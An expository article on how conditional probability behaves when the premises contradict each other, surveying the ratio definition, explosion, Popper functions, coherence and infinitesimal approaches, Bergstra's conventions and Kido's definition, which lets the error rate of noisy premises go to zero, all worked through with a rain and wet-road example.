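# Conditioning a probability distribution on inconsistent premises, and why limits are used

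## Conditional probability and what happens when premises contradict each other

Conditional probability is the probability that one statement is true if another is, such as the probability that rain is falling given that the road is wet. The usual definition divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability of the second, which is the evidence. This works as long as the evidence has some chance of being true. If the evidence consists of premises that contradict one another, its probability is zero whatever one believed beforehand, and the division gives 0/0, which is undefined. Some writers on probability regard asking for a value in this case as a mistake. Others have proposed wider definitions that do return a value, and one family of these gives each premise a small chance of error and then lets that chance shrink to zero.

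### Worlds, sentences and the prior

Kido (2024), in *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Symbolic Reasoning from Data*, uses two sentences about the weather, "rain falls" (r) and "the road gets wet" (w). Each is either true or false, which gives four combinations. Each combination is a *world* (logicians more often say "model"), a complete assignment of true or false to every basic sentence of the language. A world leaves out anything the language has no sentence for, such as the temperature or the day of the week. Each additional basic sentence doubles the number of worlds, so five sentences give 32.

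A world also determines whether any longer sentence built from r and w with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" is true. Logicians count "if r then w" as false only in the world where rain falls and the road stays dry. It is true in the other three, including the two without rain, and it doesn't mean that rain causes wetness. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds are logically equivalent, so two basic sentences generate only sixteen that differ logically, as Jaynes showed in *Probability Theory* (2003). Fifteen of these are true in at least one world, and the sixteenth, which can be written "w and not-w", is true in none.

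The *prior* is the probability distribution over worlds before conditioning on the premises. Kido gets one by counting. Of ten observations, four had neither rain nor a wet road, two had a wet road without rain, one had rain but a dry road, and three had both rain and a wet road.

| World | r | w | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | false | false | 0.4 |
| w only | false | true | 0.2 |
| r only | true | false | 0.1 |
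| both | true | true | 0.3 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the priors of the worlds in which it is true. Rain has probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and a wet road has probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. "If r then w" has probability 0.9, since it is false only in the world with prior 0.1. The arithmetic would be the same if the four priors were somebody's degrees of belief.

Sums of this kind obey the standard axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states for sentences. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that a contradiction has probability 0. A contradiction is the negation of a logical truth, so exactly one of the two must be true and their probabilities add up to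 1. Since the logical truth has probability 1, the contradiction has probability 0. This argument doesn't depend on the four numbers in the table, so no other choice of prior would give "w and not-w" a positive probability.

### Conditioning: delete, then rescale

Suppose someone now learns only that the road is wet. In artint.info's *9.1 Probability*, a chapter of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, the update gives weight 0 to every world in which this evidence is false. It then multiplies the weights of the remaining worlds by a single constant so that they sum to 1.

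Learning w deletes "neither" and "r only". The remaining weights, 0.2 for "w only" and 0.3 for "both", add up to 0.5, so the constant is 1/0.5 = 2 and the new weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Of these two worlds, it rains only in "both", so the probability of rain given a wet road, written P(r|w), is 0.6, up from 0.4. Multiplying the two weights by the same constant keeps their ratio at two to three, which is right because w is true in each world and gives no reason to favour either.

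In a single formula this is the *ratio definition*:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

For rain given wetness, the quotient is 0.3/0.5. Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950, translated from a German monograph of 1933) defines conditional probability as this quotient, with the same proviso. The denominator is the *normalising sum*, the total weight of the worlds compatible with the evidence. The problems with contradictory premises all arise from this sum, which is zero because no world is compatible with them.

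When there are several premises, the surviving worlds are those that make all of them true. For example, "r or w" deletes "neither" and "if r then w" deletes "r only". This leaves the same two worlds as before, so the probability of rain is again 0.6. The order of the premises makes no difference.

### Consistency, entailment and explosion

Deductive logic uses the same surviving worlds but ignores their weights. A list of premises is *consistent* if at least one world makes them all true, and *inconsistent* otherwise. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every world that makes all the premises true, the definition also given in artint.info's *5.1 Propositions*. The premises r and "if r then w" leave only the "both" world, where w is true, so they entail w. The premise w does not entail r, because w is true and r is false in the "w only" world.

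Kido proves that if the premises are consistent and every world where they all hold has a positive prior, then a conclusion has conditional probability 1 exactly when the premises entail it. Conditional probability then looks like a graded form of entailment, with values below 1 for conclusions that hold in only some of those worlds.

Conditional probability and entailment agree only if at least one world makes all the premises true. Premises entail a conclusion if no world makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No world makes both w and not-w true, so together they entail every conclusion. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester give this reason for the rule that everything follows from premises no world can satisfy, which logicians call *explosion*.

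Explosion, the principle that contradictory premises imply every sentence, can also be derived in steps that each seem harmless, which makes it look less like an accident of the definition. From w, we can infer "w or the moon is made of cheese", since an "or" sentence is true when either half is. Given not-w as well, the first half is false, so the second must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion, and it became orthodox only when logic became mathematical towards the end of the nineteenth century. Logics that reject it are called "paraconsistent", and they have to block one of the steps. A school of logicians in fifteenth-century Cologne gave up the last one, which infers that one half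 of an "or" sentence is true because the other is false.

### Zero over zero

The table adds the premises r, w and not-w one at a time and shows the weight left in each world before rescaling.

| Premises so far | neither | w only | r only | both | Normalising sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| r, w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| r, w, not-w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

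The probability of rain is 1 after the first premise and after the second. The third premise deletes the last world, which leaves nothing to rescale, so the probability becomes undefined rather than smaller. If w and not-w come first, the sum reaches zero before r is applied.

The probability of rain given all three premises is now 0/0. The ratio definition rearranges P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B). When P(B) and P(A and B) are both zero, this equation becomes x × 0 = 0, which is true for every x, including 1 and 0.4, so the formula doesn't determine the probability.

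In classical logic, the three premises entail every statement and its negation, including both r and not-r. In probability theory, conditioning on them gives no statement a probability, so Kido's theorem for the ordinary case lists the value as "undefined". The results differ because entailment is a claim about every surviving world, which is true by default when no worlds survive, whereas conditional probability is the share of the surviving weight that falls on worlds of a certain kind. When no weight survives, that share is zero divided by zero.

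Most textbooks exclude this case. artint.info calls the restriction to positive probability reasonable, on the ground that evidence with probability zero is impossible. This doesn't hold in general, since Kolmogorov had pointed out that an event can have probability zero without being impossible, but it does hold for contradictory premises, which are logically impossible. Jaynes, who presents probability theory as rules for an imaginary robot, spares the robot "the agony of reasoning from impossible or mutually contradictory premises" because no answer could be correct.

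There are good reasons not to condition on contradictory premises. At least one of them must be false, so calculating what would follow if all were true is a poor use of time. But this policy has a drawback, and its seriousness depends on how often such premises occur and whether anyone can tell which one is false.

### Where contradictory premises come from

Inconsistent premises turn up often, but seldom because anyone asserts a contradiction outright. Two witnesses might both report rain on the same stretch of road, with one adding that the road was wet and the other that it was dry. Each account is consistent, but pooling them gives r (it rained), w (the road was wet) and not-w. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski built the first formal paraconsistent logic around this situation in the 1940s. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes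 the logic's starting point as a discussion in which each participant's opinions may be consistent while the combined opinions are not.

Databases pool information on a larger scale. The encyclopedia's current entry attributes their contradictions to data-entry errors and the merging of several sources, and adds that cleaning up has limits because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. With r and w, one can inspect all four worlds, but a hundred basic sentences give 2^100 worlds, about 1.3 × 10^30. A contradiction can therefore go unnoticed in a large database. A program that reasoned classically from the database could then derive any answer to any query, and one that used the ratio definition would divide by zero every time, even for queries unrelated to the contradiction.

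Rules with exceptions produce contradictions in which no premise is the negation of another. Let r mean that it rained and w that the road is wet. Any two of the premises r, "if r then w" and not-w are consistent, but all three together are not. The contradiction arises because a rule that holds nine times in ten was stated as strict. A road can stay dry in the rain, perhaps because it is under a bridge, and one of Kido's ten observations is of this kind.

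Probabilistic rules can also contradict each other. In artint.info's *6.1.3.1 Semantics of Conditional Probability*, a section from an earlier edition of the textbook, an agent knows that a bird flies with probability 0.8, that an emu is certainly a bird, and that an emu flies with probability 0.001. It then learns that an animal is an emu and adds the statement P(emu) = 1. No probability distribution satisfies all four statements, because if the animal is certainly an emu, it is certainly a bird, and its probability of flying has to be both 0.8 and 0.001. The textbook's solution is to keep the first three statements and condition on "emu", which selects the worlds where the animal is an emu without asserting that there are no others.

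A similar approach works for conflicting sensor reports. If one moisture sensor reads wet and another reads dry, "w and not-w" is a contradiction, but "the first sensor reads wet and the second reads dry" is an event that may happen often. When sensors are noisy, artint.info recommends conditioning on the readings, because a robot may be wrong about what is in front of it and still know what signal it received. This avoids division by zero, but it requires knowing how often each sensor errs in each world, and a list of premises alone doesn't provide those error rates.

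People also hold contradictory beliefs, sometimes with good reason. Someone who has written a long, careful book believes each of its claims, but also believes, from experience with long books, that at least one of them is wrong. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which require an accelerating electron to radiate. Physicists drew some inferences from the theory and declined to draw others, rather than concluding that every claim about electrons was true.

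### The value in question

We would like a rule to do for r, w and not-w what the physicists did by judgement. These three reports conflict only about the road, not about the rain, so most people, asked how probable rain is given all three, would presumably say that it is certain or close to it. The ratio definition doesn't support that answer, and explosion supports it only in the sense that it equally supports the opposite.

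A principled value for P(r | r, w, not-w) would have to come from a rule that can be stated in advance for any finite list of premises. The rule should agree with the ratio definition whenever the premises are consistent. Its results should also obey the axioms of probability, so it cannot copy classical logic, which derives both r and not-r from these premises, because the two cannot both have probability 1. Its assumptions should be explicit, because even the everyday answer relies on some. That answer treats the report of rain as independent of the contradictory reports about the road, but if one careless observer supplied all three reports, the contradiction would be a reason to doubt the rain as well.

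## Zero-probability evidence, contradictions, and values assigned by convention

The ratio definition also fails for some consistent evidence, and most work on zero denominators concerns that case. Philosophers and mathematicians have built several theories that assign a value for such evidence. None of them gives a usable probability of rain given r, w and not-w, because each either excludes contradictions or gives every sentence the value 1 given a contradiction.

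### Possible, but with probability zero

If an infinitely fine dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line one unit long, the probability that it hits a given stretch is the length of that stretch. The probability that it hits exactly the point 1/4 is therefore 0. But the dart has to land somewhere, and wherever it lands, an event of probability zero has happened. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, makes the same point about a fair coin tossed forever. Every particular sequence, including heads every time, has probability 0, but one of them will occur.

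Such zeros can occur even with finitely many worlds. Suppose Kido's ten observations had all come from a rainy week in which the road never dried. Counting would then give the worlds "neither" and "r only" a prior of 0, so not-w would have probability 0 even though it is true in both. Conditioning also creates such zeros. Anyone who learns w and rescales the weights gives not-w probability 0 from then on, although a dry road is still logically possible.

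Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, calls the set of consistent sentences with probability zero the "critical zone". A sentence in this zone is true in some worlds, so it makes sense to ask how probable those worlds are relative to one another, even if the prior gives each of them 0 and so doesn't determine the answer. The conjunction "r and w and not-w" is outside the zone because it is a contradiction, true in no world, so there are no worlds to compare.

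For sentences in the critical zone, which are consistent but have probability zero, approximation sometimes gives the conditional probability. To find the probability that the dart hit 1/4, given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, one can put a short interval around each point and let both intervals shrink. If they always have equal widths, the answer is 1/2 at every stage and in the limit. If the interval around 3/4 is always twice as wide as the other, the limit is 1/3. Makinson credits this workaround to the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi and warns that the outcome depends on the approximating sequence, as in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. With r and w, the method can't be applied to a contradiction. Every consistent sentence is true in at least one whole world, so no sequence of consistent sentences shrinks gradually to "r and w and not-w".

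### Conditional probability as the starting point

The ratio definition computes conditional probabilities from unconditional ones, and Hájek argues that this is the wrong way round. The probability that the dart hit 1/4, given that it hit 1/4, is obviously 1, but the definition leaves it undefined. Someone who has learned that a die landed odd should still be able to say that the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is 1. In other cases the denominator doesn't exist. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, and one can know this without assigning any probability to Joe's tossing it.

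Hájek also proves that gaps of this sort are unavoidable. In any collection of mutually exclusive propositions, at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have probability 1/3 or more, and so on. So all those with an ordinary positive probability can be listed one after another. A line has too many points for such a list. Hájek derives from this the "Four Horn theorem", which states that any assignment of probabilities over a domain of that size leaves uncountably many propositions (more than a list can hold) with a probability that is zero, infinitely small, vague or missing.

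Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion. The unconditional probability of a sentence is then its probability given a logical truth, and the ratio formula becomes a constraint that holds whenever both of its terms exist and the denominator is positive. This argument is strong for possible evidence but does not extend to contradictions. Hájek treats it as self-evident that a proposition has probability 1 given itself, but restricts this principle to non-empty propositions, which excludes contradictions.

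Several sets of axioms take conditional probability as basic, and the best known is Karl Popper's. Makinson arranges them around three rules due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which P(x|a) is no longer a quotient:

1. If a and b are logically equivalent, conditioning on a gives the same values as conditioning on b.
2. For each condition a, the values P(x|a) either form an ordinary probability function or equal 1 for every sentence x. In both cases P(a|a) = 1.
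3. P(x and y|a) = P(x|a) × P(y|a and x).

For a Popper function, P(·|a) must also be an ordinary probability function whenever a has positive unconditional probability. The ratio definition then follows from the third rule. If T is a logical truth, P(a and x|T) = P(a|T) × P(x|a), and dividing by P(a|T) when it is above zero gives the ratio.

Now let the condition be a contradiction, k. By the second rule, P(k|k) = 1. An ordinary probability function assigns 0 to every contradiction, so the values given k can't form one, and the only alternative is 1 for every sentence. Given r, w and not-w, a Popper function therefore assigns probability 1 to rain, to no rain, and to the moon being made of cheese, which is the probabilistic form of explosion. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, start from slightly different axioms,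 reach the same constant value, and interpret it as a sign that the condition is impossible.

The systems that Makinson compares differ over the critical zone. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's, from 1940, gives an ordinary probability function for every consistent condition. Popper's leaves this open, so some consistent sentences may be so unbelievable that accepting them would commit a person to believing everything. Rudolf Carnap's, from 1950, leaves the zone empty by requiring every consistent sentence to have positive probability. Learning w by conditioning violates that requirement when not-w is consistent, because not-w then has probability 0. In Makinson's versions of all these systems, conditioning on a contradiction gives every sentence the value 1, though he notes that Carnap's could equally be left undefined there.

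Rényi's conditional probability spaces don't allow conditioning on contradictions. Each space comes with a list of events on which conditioning is permitted. In Halpern's (2018) definition, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, events are sets of worlds, and the list can't contain the empty set, which is the set of worlds where a contradiction is true. Including it would make the other rules inconsistent. An event has probability 1 given itself, so the empty set given the empty set would have probability 1. But probabilities of non-overlapping events add up, and the empty set doesn't overlap with itself and its union with itself is still the empty set, so this probability would also have to equal twice itself, which only 0 does. Popper functions allow contradictory conditions and avoid the inconsistency by giving up additivity for them.

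The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti based conditional probability on bets, and later writers developed this into the coherence approach. In the version in Pfeifer and Sanfilippo's *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021), saying that rain has probability x given a wet road means being willing to pay x for a ticket. The ticket pays 1 if the road is wet and it rained, and nothing if the road is wet and it didn't rain. If the road is dry, the seller refunds the price. A set of prices is coherent if no finite combination of bets guarantees a gain or guarantees a loss, ignoring cases in which the seller refunds every bet.

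This test works for a condition of probability zero, because the condition might still come true, and then the bet would stand. If the condition doesn't settle whether the sentence is true, any price from 0 to 1 is coherent on its own, and only the other bets can narrow the range. A bet on rain given "the road is wet and not wet", however, is off in all four worlds. The buyer always gets the money back, so no price can lose money, whether it is 0.4 or 17. Betting therefore gives no reason to assign any number, and Pfeifer and Sanfilippo leave the value undefined. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described supposing the "if" part of a conditional as adding it to one's stock of beliefs, and Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, says it makes no sense to add a contradiction.

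### Ranked distributions and infinitely small probabilities

Another way to handle zero-probability evidence is to use a lexicographic probability system, a sequence of probability distributions in order of importance, which the game theorists Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel introduced in 1991. As Halpern describes it, one can think of each distribution as a hypothesis about how the world works. If the evidence has probability zero under a hypothesis, that hypothesis is discarded and the next one is used.

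Suppose someone who is certain of r and w hears not-w. The leading distribution puts probability 1 on the world "both", so it gives not-w probability 0. The reserve distribution might spread its weight over the other three worlds in proportion to Kido's counts, which were four for "neither", two for "w only" and one for "r only". Conditioning on not-w then leaves "neither" and "r only", and the probability of rain becomes 1/5. But the original beliefs don't determine which reserve distribution to use. One that puts all its weight on "r only" is just as legitimate, and it keeps the probability of rain at 1.

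This procedure produces an answer from three premises that can't all be true, but only by conditioning on not-w alone and giving up w. It keeps whichever of w and not-w came last. If the condition is the whole conjunction "r and w and not-w", every distribution in the sequence assigns it probability 0, so conditioning is undefined in Halpern's account too.

Even for possible events, specifying the reserves takes more information than one might expect. Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, describe tossing a fair coin whose edge is half amber and half blue. Landing on the edge has probability zero. A second coin is then tossed, and the mix of colours on its edge depends on the first result. They specify the usual probabilities for each toss and the chance of each colour if a coin lands on its edge. They then ask for the probability that the first coin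 landed heads and the second on its blue edge, given that exactly one of the two landed on its edge. The answer can be anything from 0 to 2/3, because the specified probabilities don't determine the relative likelihood of the different ways to get exactly one edge landing, which all have probability zero.

Infinitesimals make such comparisons possible within one distribution. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, defines an infinitesimal as a number whose size is below 1/n for every positive whole number n. Zero is the only infinitesimal real number, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that larger number systems can contain positive infinitesimals and keep the usual arithmetic. Bernstein and Wattenberg used such a system in 1969 to give every point on the dart line a positive probability. The ratio definition then applies without change. If 1/4 and 3/4 each have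 probability ε, the probability that the dart hit 1/4, given that it hit one of the two, is ε/(2ε), or 1/2.

Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal ε is. The existence proofs rely on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without constructing them, and they yield many rival number systems with no way to single one out. Brickhill and Horsten prove that every probability function of the infinitesimal kind they study lies infinitely close to some Popper function, and vice versa, so anyone who trusts one theory has reason to trust the other. Halpern shows that when there are finitely many worlds, lexicographic systems and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent for comparing expected values.

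Infinitesimals don't give contradictions a positive probability, though. In Brickhill and Horsten's theory, as in Carnap's, the impossible event is the only one with a probability of exactly 0. The argument from the axioms is the same as for ordinary numbers, and it rules out even an infinitesimal value.

### Whether possible events need a value at all

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, doubts that these extensions are worth having even for possible events. Hájek says that the probability of 1/4, given that the dart hit 1/4 or 3/4, is surely 1/2. Myrvold replies by restating the problem in terms of Y, the square root of the point X that the dart hits. X is 1/4 or 3/4 exactly when Y is 1/2 or about 0.87. But Y has density 2y, so it is about 1.73 times as likely to fall close to 0.87 as equally close to 1/2. Someone who met the problem in terms of Y might well answer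 the same question with 1/(1 + 1.73), or about 0.37.

One could assign the two points equal probabilities whatever the distribution. Then, given that the outcome is either 1/2 or 9/10, the two would be equally probable even under a distribution with a sharp peak at 1/2, which looks odd. Either answer is a choice, and Myrvold objects that people present it as a discovery.

Sometimes no choice of conditional probabilities is satisfactory. The philosopher Cian Dorr imagines a fair coin flipped every day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. Given that it lands heads on every day after today, the probability of heads today should remain 1/2, because the flips are independent. But the set-up also looks the same from every day, and Dorr proves that if conditional probabilities respect this sameness, heads today must have probability 1. His proof assumes that, given heads on all past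 days or on all future days, each of these two alternatives has positive probability. Under that assumption, no conditional probabilities can meet both requirements. Myrvold would rather keep both and leave these conditional probabilities undefined.

Myrvold allows that conditioning on an event of probability zero is sometimes unambiguous. Thomas Bayes described throwing a ball onto a square table of unit width and then throwing a second one. If the first lands at distance x from the left side, the second has probability x of landing to the left of it. Each exact x has probability zero, but the set-up determines the conditional probability. Even then, Myrvold points out, one can restate everything in terms of regions with positive probability.

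Myrvold also argues that real evidence never requires conditioning on events of probability zero, because a laboratory instrument has only finitely many distinguishable readings. That seems right for points on a line, and it makes Hájek's examples much less pressing. The argument does not apply to contradictory premises, which can be stated in three short sentences without infinite precision.

### Why changing the prior doesn't help

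One can try to repair a zero in the prior by replacing it with a small positive number and letting that number shrink. In the rainy-week example, where the road was never dry, we can give "r only" the prior ε and "neither" the prior 3ε, and subtract the total of 4ε from the other two worlds. The probability of rain given not-w is then ε/(4ε), or 1/4, however small ε is. The 1:3 ratio is arbitrary, and a different ratio would give a different value, but the conditional probability is now defined.

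The same repair fails for a contradiction. Let k be "r and w and not-w", and let P₁, P₂, P₃, … be any sequence of probability functions, whether or not it approaches the original prior.

- No world makes k true, so Pₙ(k) = 0 for every n.
- No world makes "r and k" true either, so Pₙ(r and k) = 0 for every n.
- Hence Pₙ(r|k) is 0/0 for every n, and a sequence whose terms are all undefined has no limit.

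Adding more basic sentences to the language wouldn't change this, because it splits each world into more specific ones without creating any in which the road is both wet and not wet. An approximation that works has to change something other than the prior, such as the rule that conditioning on a premise removes every world in which the premise is false.

### Three conventions for a zero denominator

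When no calculation produces a value, we can stipulate one. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (Bergstra, 2018) does this in a discussion of how courts should combine expert evidence. It uses an arithmetic where x/0 = 0 for every x. Bergstra treats this rule as a convention, one of several that would give every division a result. Under it, the plain quotient equals 0 whenever the condition has probability zero.

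The other two conventions add a correction. One formula is

(P(x and y) − P(y)) / P(y) + 1.

If P(y) is positive, the −1 and the +1 cancel and the ratio definition is left. If P(y) is zero, the fraction is 0 and the value is 1. Putting P(x) in place of 1 gives

(P(x and y) − P(y) × P(x)) / P(y) + P(x),

which is again the ordinary quotient if P(y) is positive, and falls back on the prior P(x) if it is zero. Bergstra calls this version "safe".

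The table applies all three to Kido's prior, in which rain has probability 0.4, with the contradictory condition "r and w and not-w".

| Convention | Rain | No rain | Rain or no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the prior, P(x) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Under the convention of 0, a logical truth has probability 0 instead of 1. Under the convention of 1, "rain" and "no rain" each have probability 1, so their probabilities add up to 2. Since the two exclude each other, the sum should equal the probability of "rain or no rain", which is 1. Bergstra observes that only the prior convention yields a probability function.

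The convention of 1 also has the advantage that P(x|y) equals the probability of "if y then x" when y has probability zero. That conditional is true in every world where y is false, so its probability is then 1. Makinson compares the convention with what logicians call expansion, which means adding a new belief and keeping all the old ones. Anyone who expands with a sentence that contradicts what they already believe ends up believing everything.

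The prior convention has a rationale too. Makinson describes a "screened" form of conditional probability, in which a condition that is too unbelievable to take seriously leaves one's probabilities unchanged. This is sensible for a single absurd claim, but it works poorly for three reports of which one is undisputed. After r alone, and again after r and w, the probability of rain was 1. Adding not-w returns it to 0.4, its value before any reports, so the convention discards the report of rain even though the reports conflict only about the road.

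It also breaks the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. Since "rain and rain" is the same as "rain", the rule requires P(r|k) = P(r|k) × P(r|k and r). But "k and r" is also a contradiction, so both factors on the right are 0.4, and the equation becomes 0.4 = 0.16. Makinson uses this argument to show that the multiplication rule can't hold without restriction for screened probabilities.

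### Adams's value of 1 and what people do

Pfeifer (2013) reports in *The new psychology of reasoning* that Ernest Adams, a philosopher who developed a probabilistic logic of conditionals, suggested in 1998 that P(C|A) should be 1 by default if P(A) is 0. Pfeifer objects that this is incoherent because, as the table shows, P(not-C|A) would also be 1, and the two ought to sum to 1. Still, Adams's default might correctly describe how people reason, and Pfeifer treats it as a hypothesis to test.

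In Pfeifer's experiment, twenty Cambridge students, none of them studying mathematics, philosophy, computer science or psychology, looked at pictures of dice. Each side was black or white and carried a shape, but question marks covered some of the sides. The students said how sure they could be that a sentence such as "If the side facing up shows black, then the side shows a circle" holds, and they could give a lower and an upper bound. After three practice trials, each student completed 17 tasks, for a total of 340 answers.

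The bounds a student gives show how they understand "if". One die had a black circle, a black side with a different shape, two white sides and two covered sides. "If black, then a circle" holds in one to three cases out of four as a conditional probability, and in three to five cases out of six if it means "not black, or a circle". Of the 340 answers, 65.6% fitted conditional probability, 5.6% fitted "black and a circle", and only one answer (0.3%) fitted "not black, or a circle". The share that fitted conditional probability rose with practice, from 38.3% in the first three tasks to 83.3% in the last three.

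The final task came closest to a zero denominator, because the die might have had no squares. Three sides showed white circles and three were covered, and the sentence was "If the side facing up shows a square, then the side shows black". Eighteen of the twenty students answered that the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Pfeifer acknowledges that this doesn't count against Adams's default. In a follow-up study with similar tasks, nobody reported considering a die without squares. Most had imagined black squares behind the covers and then white ones, which gives the same range under every theory.

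An earlier experiment by Pfeifer and Kleiter does bear on Adams's default. It used the argument form "C, therefore if A then C", which leads from "Bill Gates is a billionaire" to "If Bill Gates is bankrupt, Bill Gates is a billionaire". If C has probability 1, then P(C|A) is 1 whenever A has positive probability, and Adams's default makes it 1 when A has probability zero. People who reason that way should therefore regard the conclusion as certain. In the coherence approach, P(C|A) may be anything from 0 to 1, because A may have probability zero. In a task that called the premise "absolutely certain", 69% of the 16 participants judged that nothing followed about the conditional.

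Pfeifer calls this strong evidence against the default, but it comes from about eleven people and depends on their taking "absolutely certain" to mean a probability of exactly 1. For any lower probability, the ratio definition also leaves the conclusion open. The task didn't involve contradictions, so at most the result shows that people don't automatically assign 1 when a condition is possible but has probability zero.

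### Why the conjunction is the wrong thing to condition on

Each of the three conventions gives the same probability of rain for every contradiction. If the reports had been not-r, w and not-w, the prior convention would still have given 0.4 and the convention of 1 would still have given 1, even though the original list contains an undisputed report of rain and this one contains an undisputed report of no rain.

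"r and w and not-w" and "not-r and w and not-w" are logically equivalent, since no world makes either of them true. By van Fraassen's first rule they must yield the same conditional probabilities, and so must any two contradictions. Any convention that joins the premises into one sentence and treats equivalent sentences alike therefore cannot make rain probable given one set of premises and improbable given the other.

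The multiplication rule restricts these values further. Suppose some rule assigns each sentence x the same value q(x) given any contradiction. The calculation that turned 0.4 into 0.16 applies to every sentence, so q(x) must equal its own square and can only be 0 or 1. If q is also a probability function over the four worlds, it must put all its weight on a single world, as though the contradiction had revealed exactly what the weather was. To give a sensible answer for r, w and not-w, a rule therefore has to treat the premises separately, so that the report of rain can count even when the two reports about the road cancel out.

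## The limit definition: letting the error rate of the premises go to zero

For each premise to count separately, a premise that is false in a world must lower that world's weight without deleting it. Hiroyuki Kido, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, has worked on such a definition since 2020. It treats each premise as a slightly unreliable report. One conditions on the reports in the ordinary way, then lets their error rate go to zero. When the premises are r, w and not-w, rain has probability 1 in the limit.

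### Premises as noisy reports

Kido and Okamoto (2020), in *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction*, treat the interpretation of sentences as noisy. A sentence that is true in a world is interpreted as true with probability μ, and a sentence that is false there is interpreted as true with probability 1−μ. We call 1−μ the *error rate* and write it as ε. The model is like a witness who answers any question wrongly with probability ε. Kido (2022), in *Towards Unifying Perceptual Reasoning and Logical Reasoning*, describes μ more abstractly, as the extent to which one takes a world for granted when interpreting sentences, but the arithmetic is the same.

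The model also assumes that, within any given world, an error about one premise makes an error about another neither more nor less likely. The probabilities for the separate premises therefore multiply. A world that makes s of the n premises true gets a factor of 1−ε for each of those s, and a factor of ε for each of the other n−s:

weight = prior × (1−ε)^s × ε^(n−s).

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the updated probabilities. If ε is 0, a world that makes every premise true keeps its prior as its weight and every other world gets 0, which is the old rule of deleting worlds and rescaling. If ε is above 0, every world with a positive prior keeps a positive probability. If a premise is true in one world and false in another, the report of that premise multiplies the odds of the first world against the second by (1−ε)/ε, its *Bayes factor*. At an error rate of 1%, the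 Bayes factor is 99.

Kido derives the independence of the readings from classical logic, in which the truth value of one sentence in a given world can't change the truth value of another. That argument works when ε is 0, because the world then determines every reading. Once errors are possible, logic doesn't determine whether they tend to occur together, so independence is an additional assumption.

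The answer for r, w and not-w depends on how the errors in the three reports are related. Suppose one observer supplies all three. With probability 1−ε the observer is attentive and gets everything right. Otherwise the observer is distracted and each report is a coin toss. An attentive observer would never report both w and not-w, so the contradiction means the observer was distracted. The report of rain is then no evidence either way, and the probability of rain stays at its prior value of 0.4 however small ε is.

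### Rain given r, w and not-w

With independent errors and Kido's prior, the four worlds get these weights:

| World | Prior | Factor for r | Factor for w | Factor for not-w | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | ε | ε | 1−ε | 0.4 ε²(1−ε) |
| w only | 0.2 | ε | 1−ε | ε | 0.2 ε²(1−ε) |
| r only | 0.1 | 1−ε | ε | 1−ε | 0.1 ε(1−ε)² |
| both | 0.3 | 1−ε | 1−ε | ε | 0.3 ε(1−ε)² |

The two worlds without rain make one premise true, and the two worlds with rain make two premises true. The normalising sum is 0.6ε²(1−ε) + 0.4ε(1−ε)², and the rainy worlds contribute the second term. Both terms contain the factor ε(1−ε). Cancelling it gives the probability that it rained:

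0.4(1−ε) / (0.6ε + 0.4(1−ε)).

Kido's own calculation has one more step, because the query "rain" also passes through the noise. In a rainy world it comes out true with probability 1−ε, and in a world without rain with probability ε. Each group of worlds in the numerator therefore gets another factor:

P(r | r, w, not-w) = (0.6ε² + 0.4(1−ε)²) / (0.6ε + 0.4(1−ε)).

The premise r and the query r are two separate readings of one sentence, so the factor for r appears squared.

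| Error rate ε | Probability that it rained | Probability that a new reading of "rain" comes out true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |
| limit as ε goes to 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an error rate of one half, each report is equally likely to be right or wrong, so rain keeps its prior probability and a new reading is equally likely to come out either way. At 0.1, the two columns differ by seven percentage points. The probability that it rained is the better answer to a question about the weather, since a new reading could be wrong even if it did rain. The noisy query also breaks one of the axioms as long as ε is positive. "Rain or no rain" is true in every world, so the axioms require it to have probability 1, but the noisy query gives it probability 1−ε. Both the violation and the difference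 between the columns disappear in the limit.

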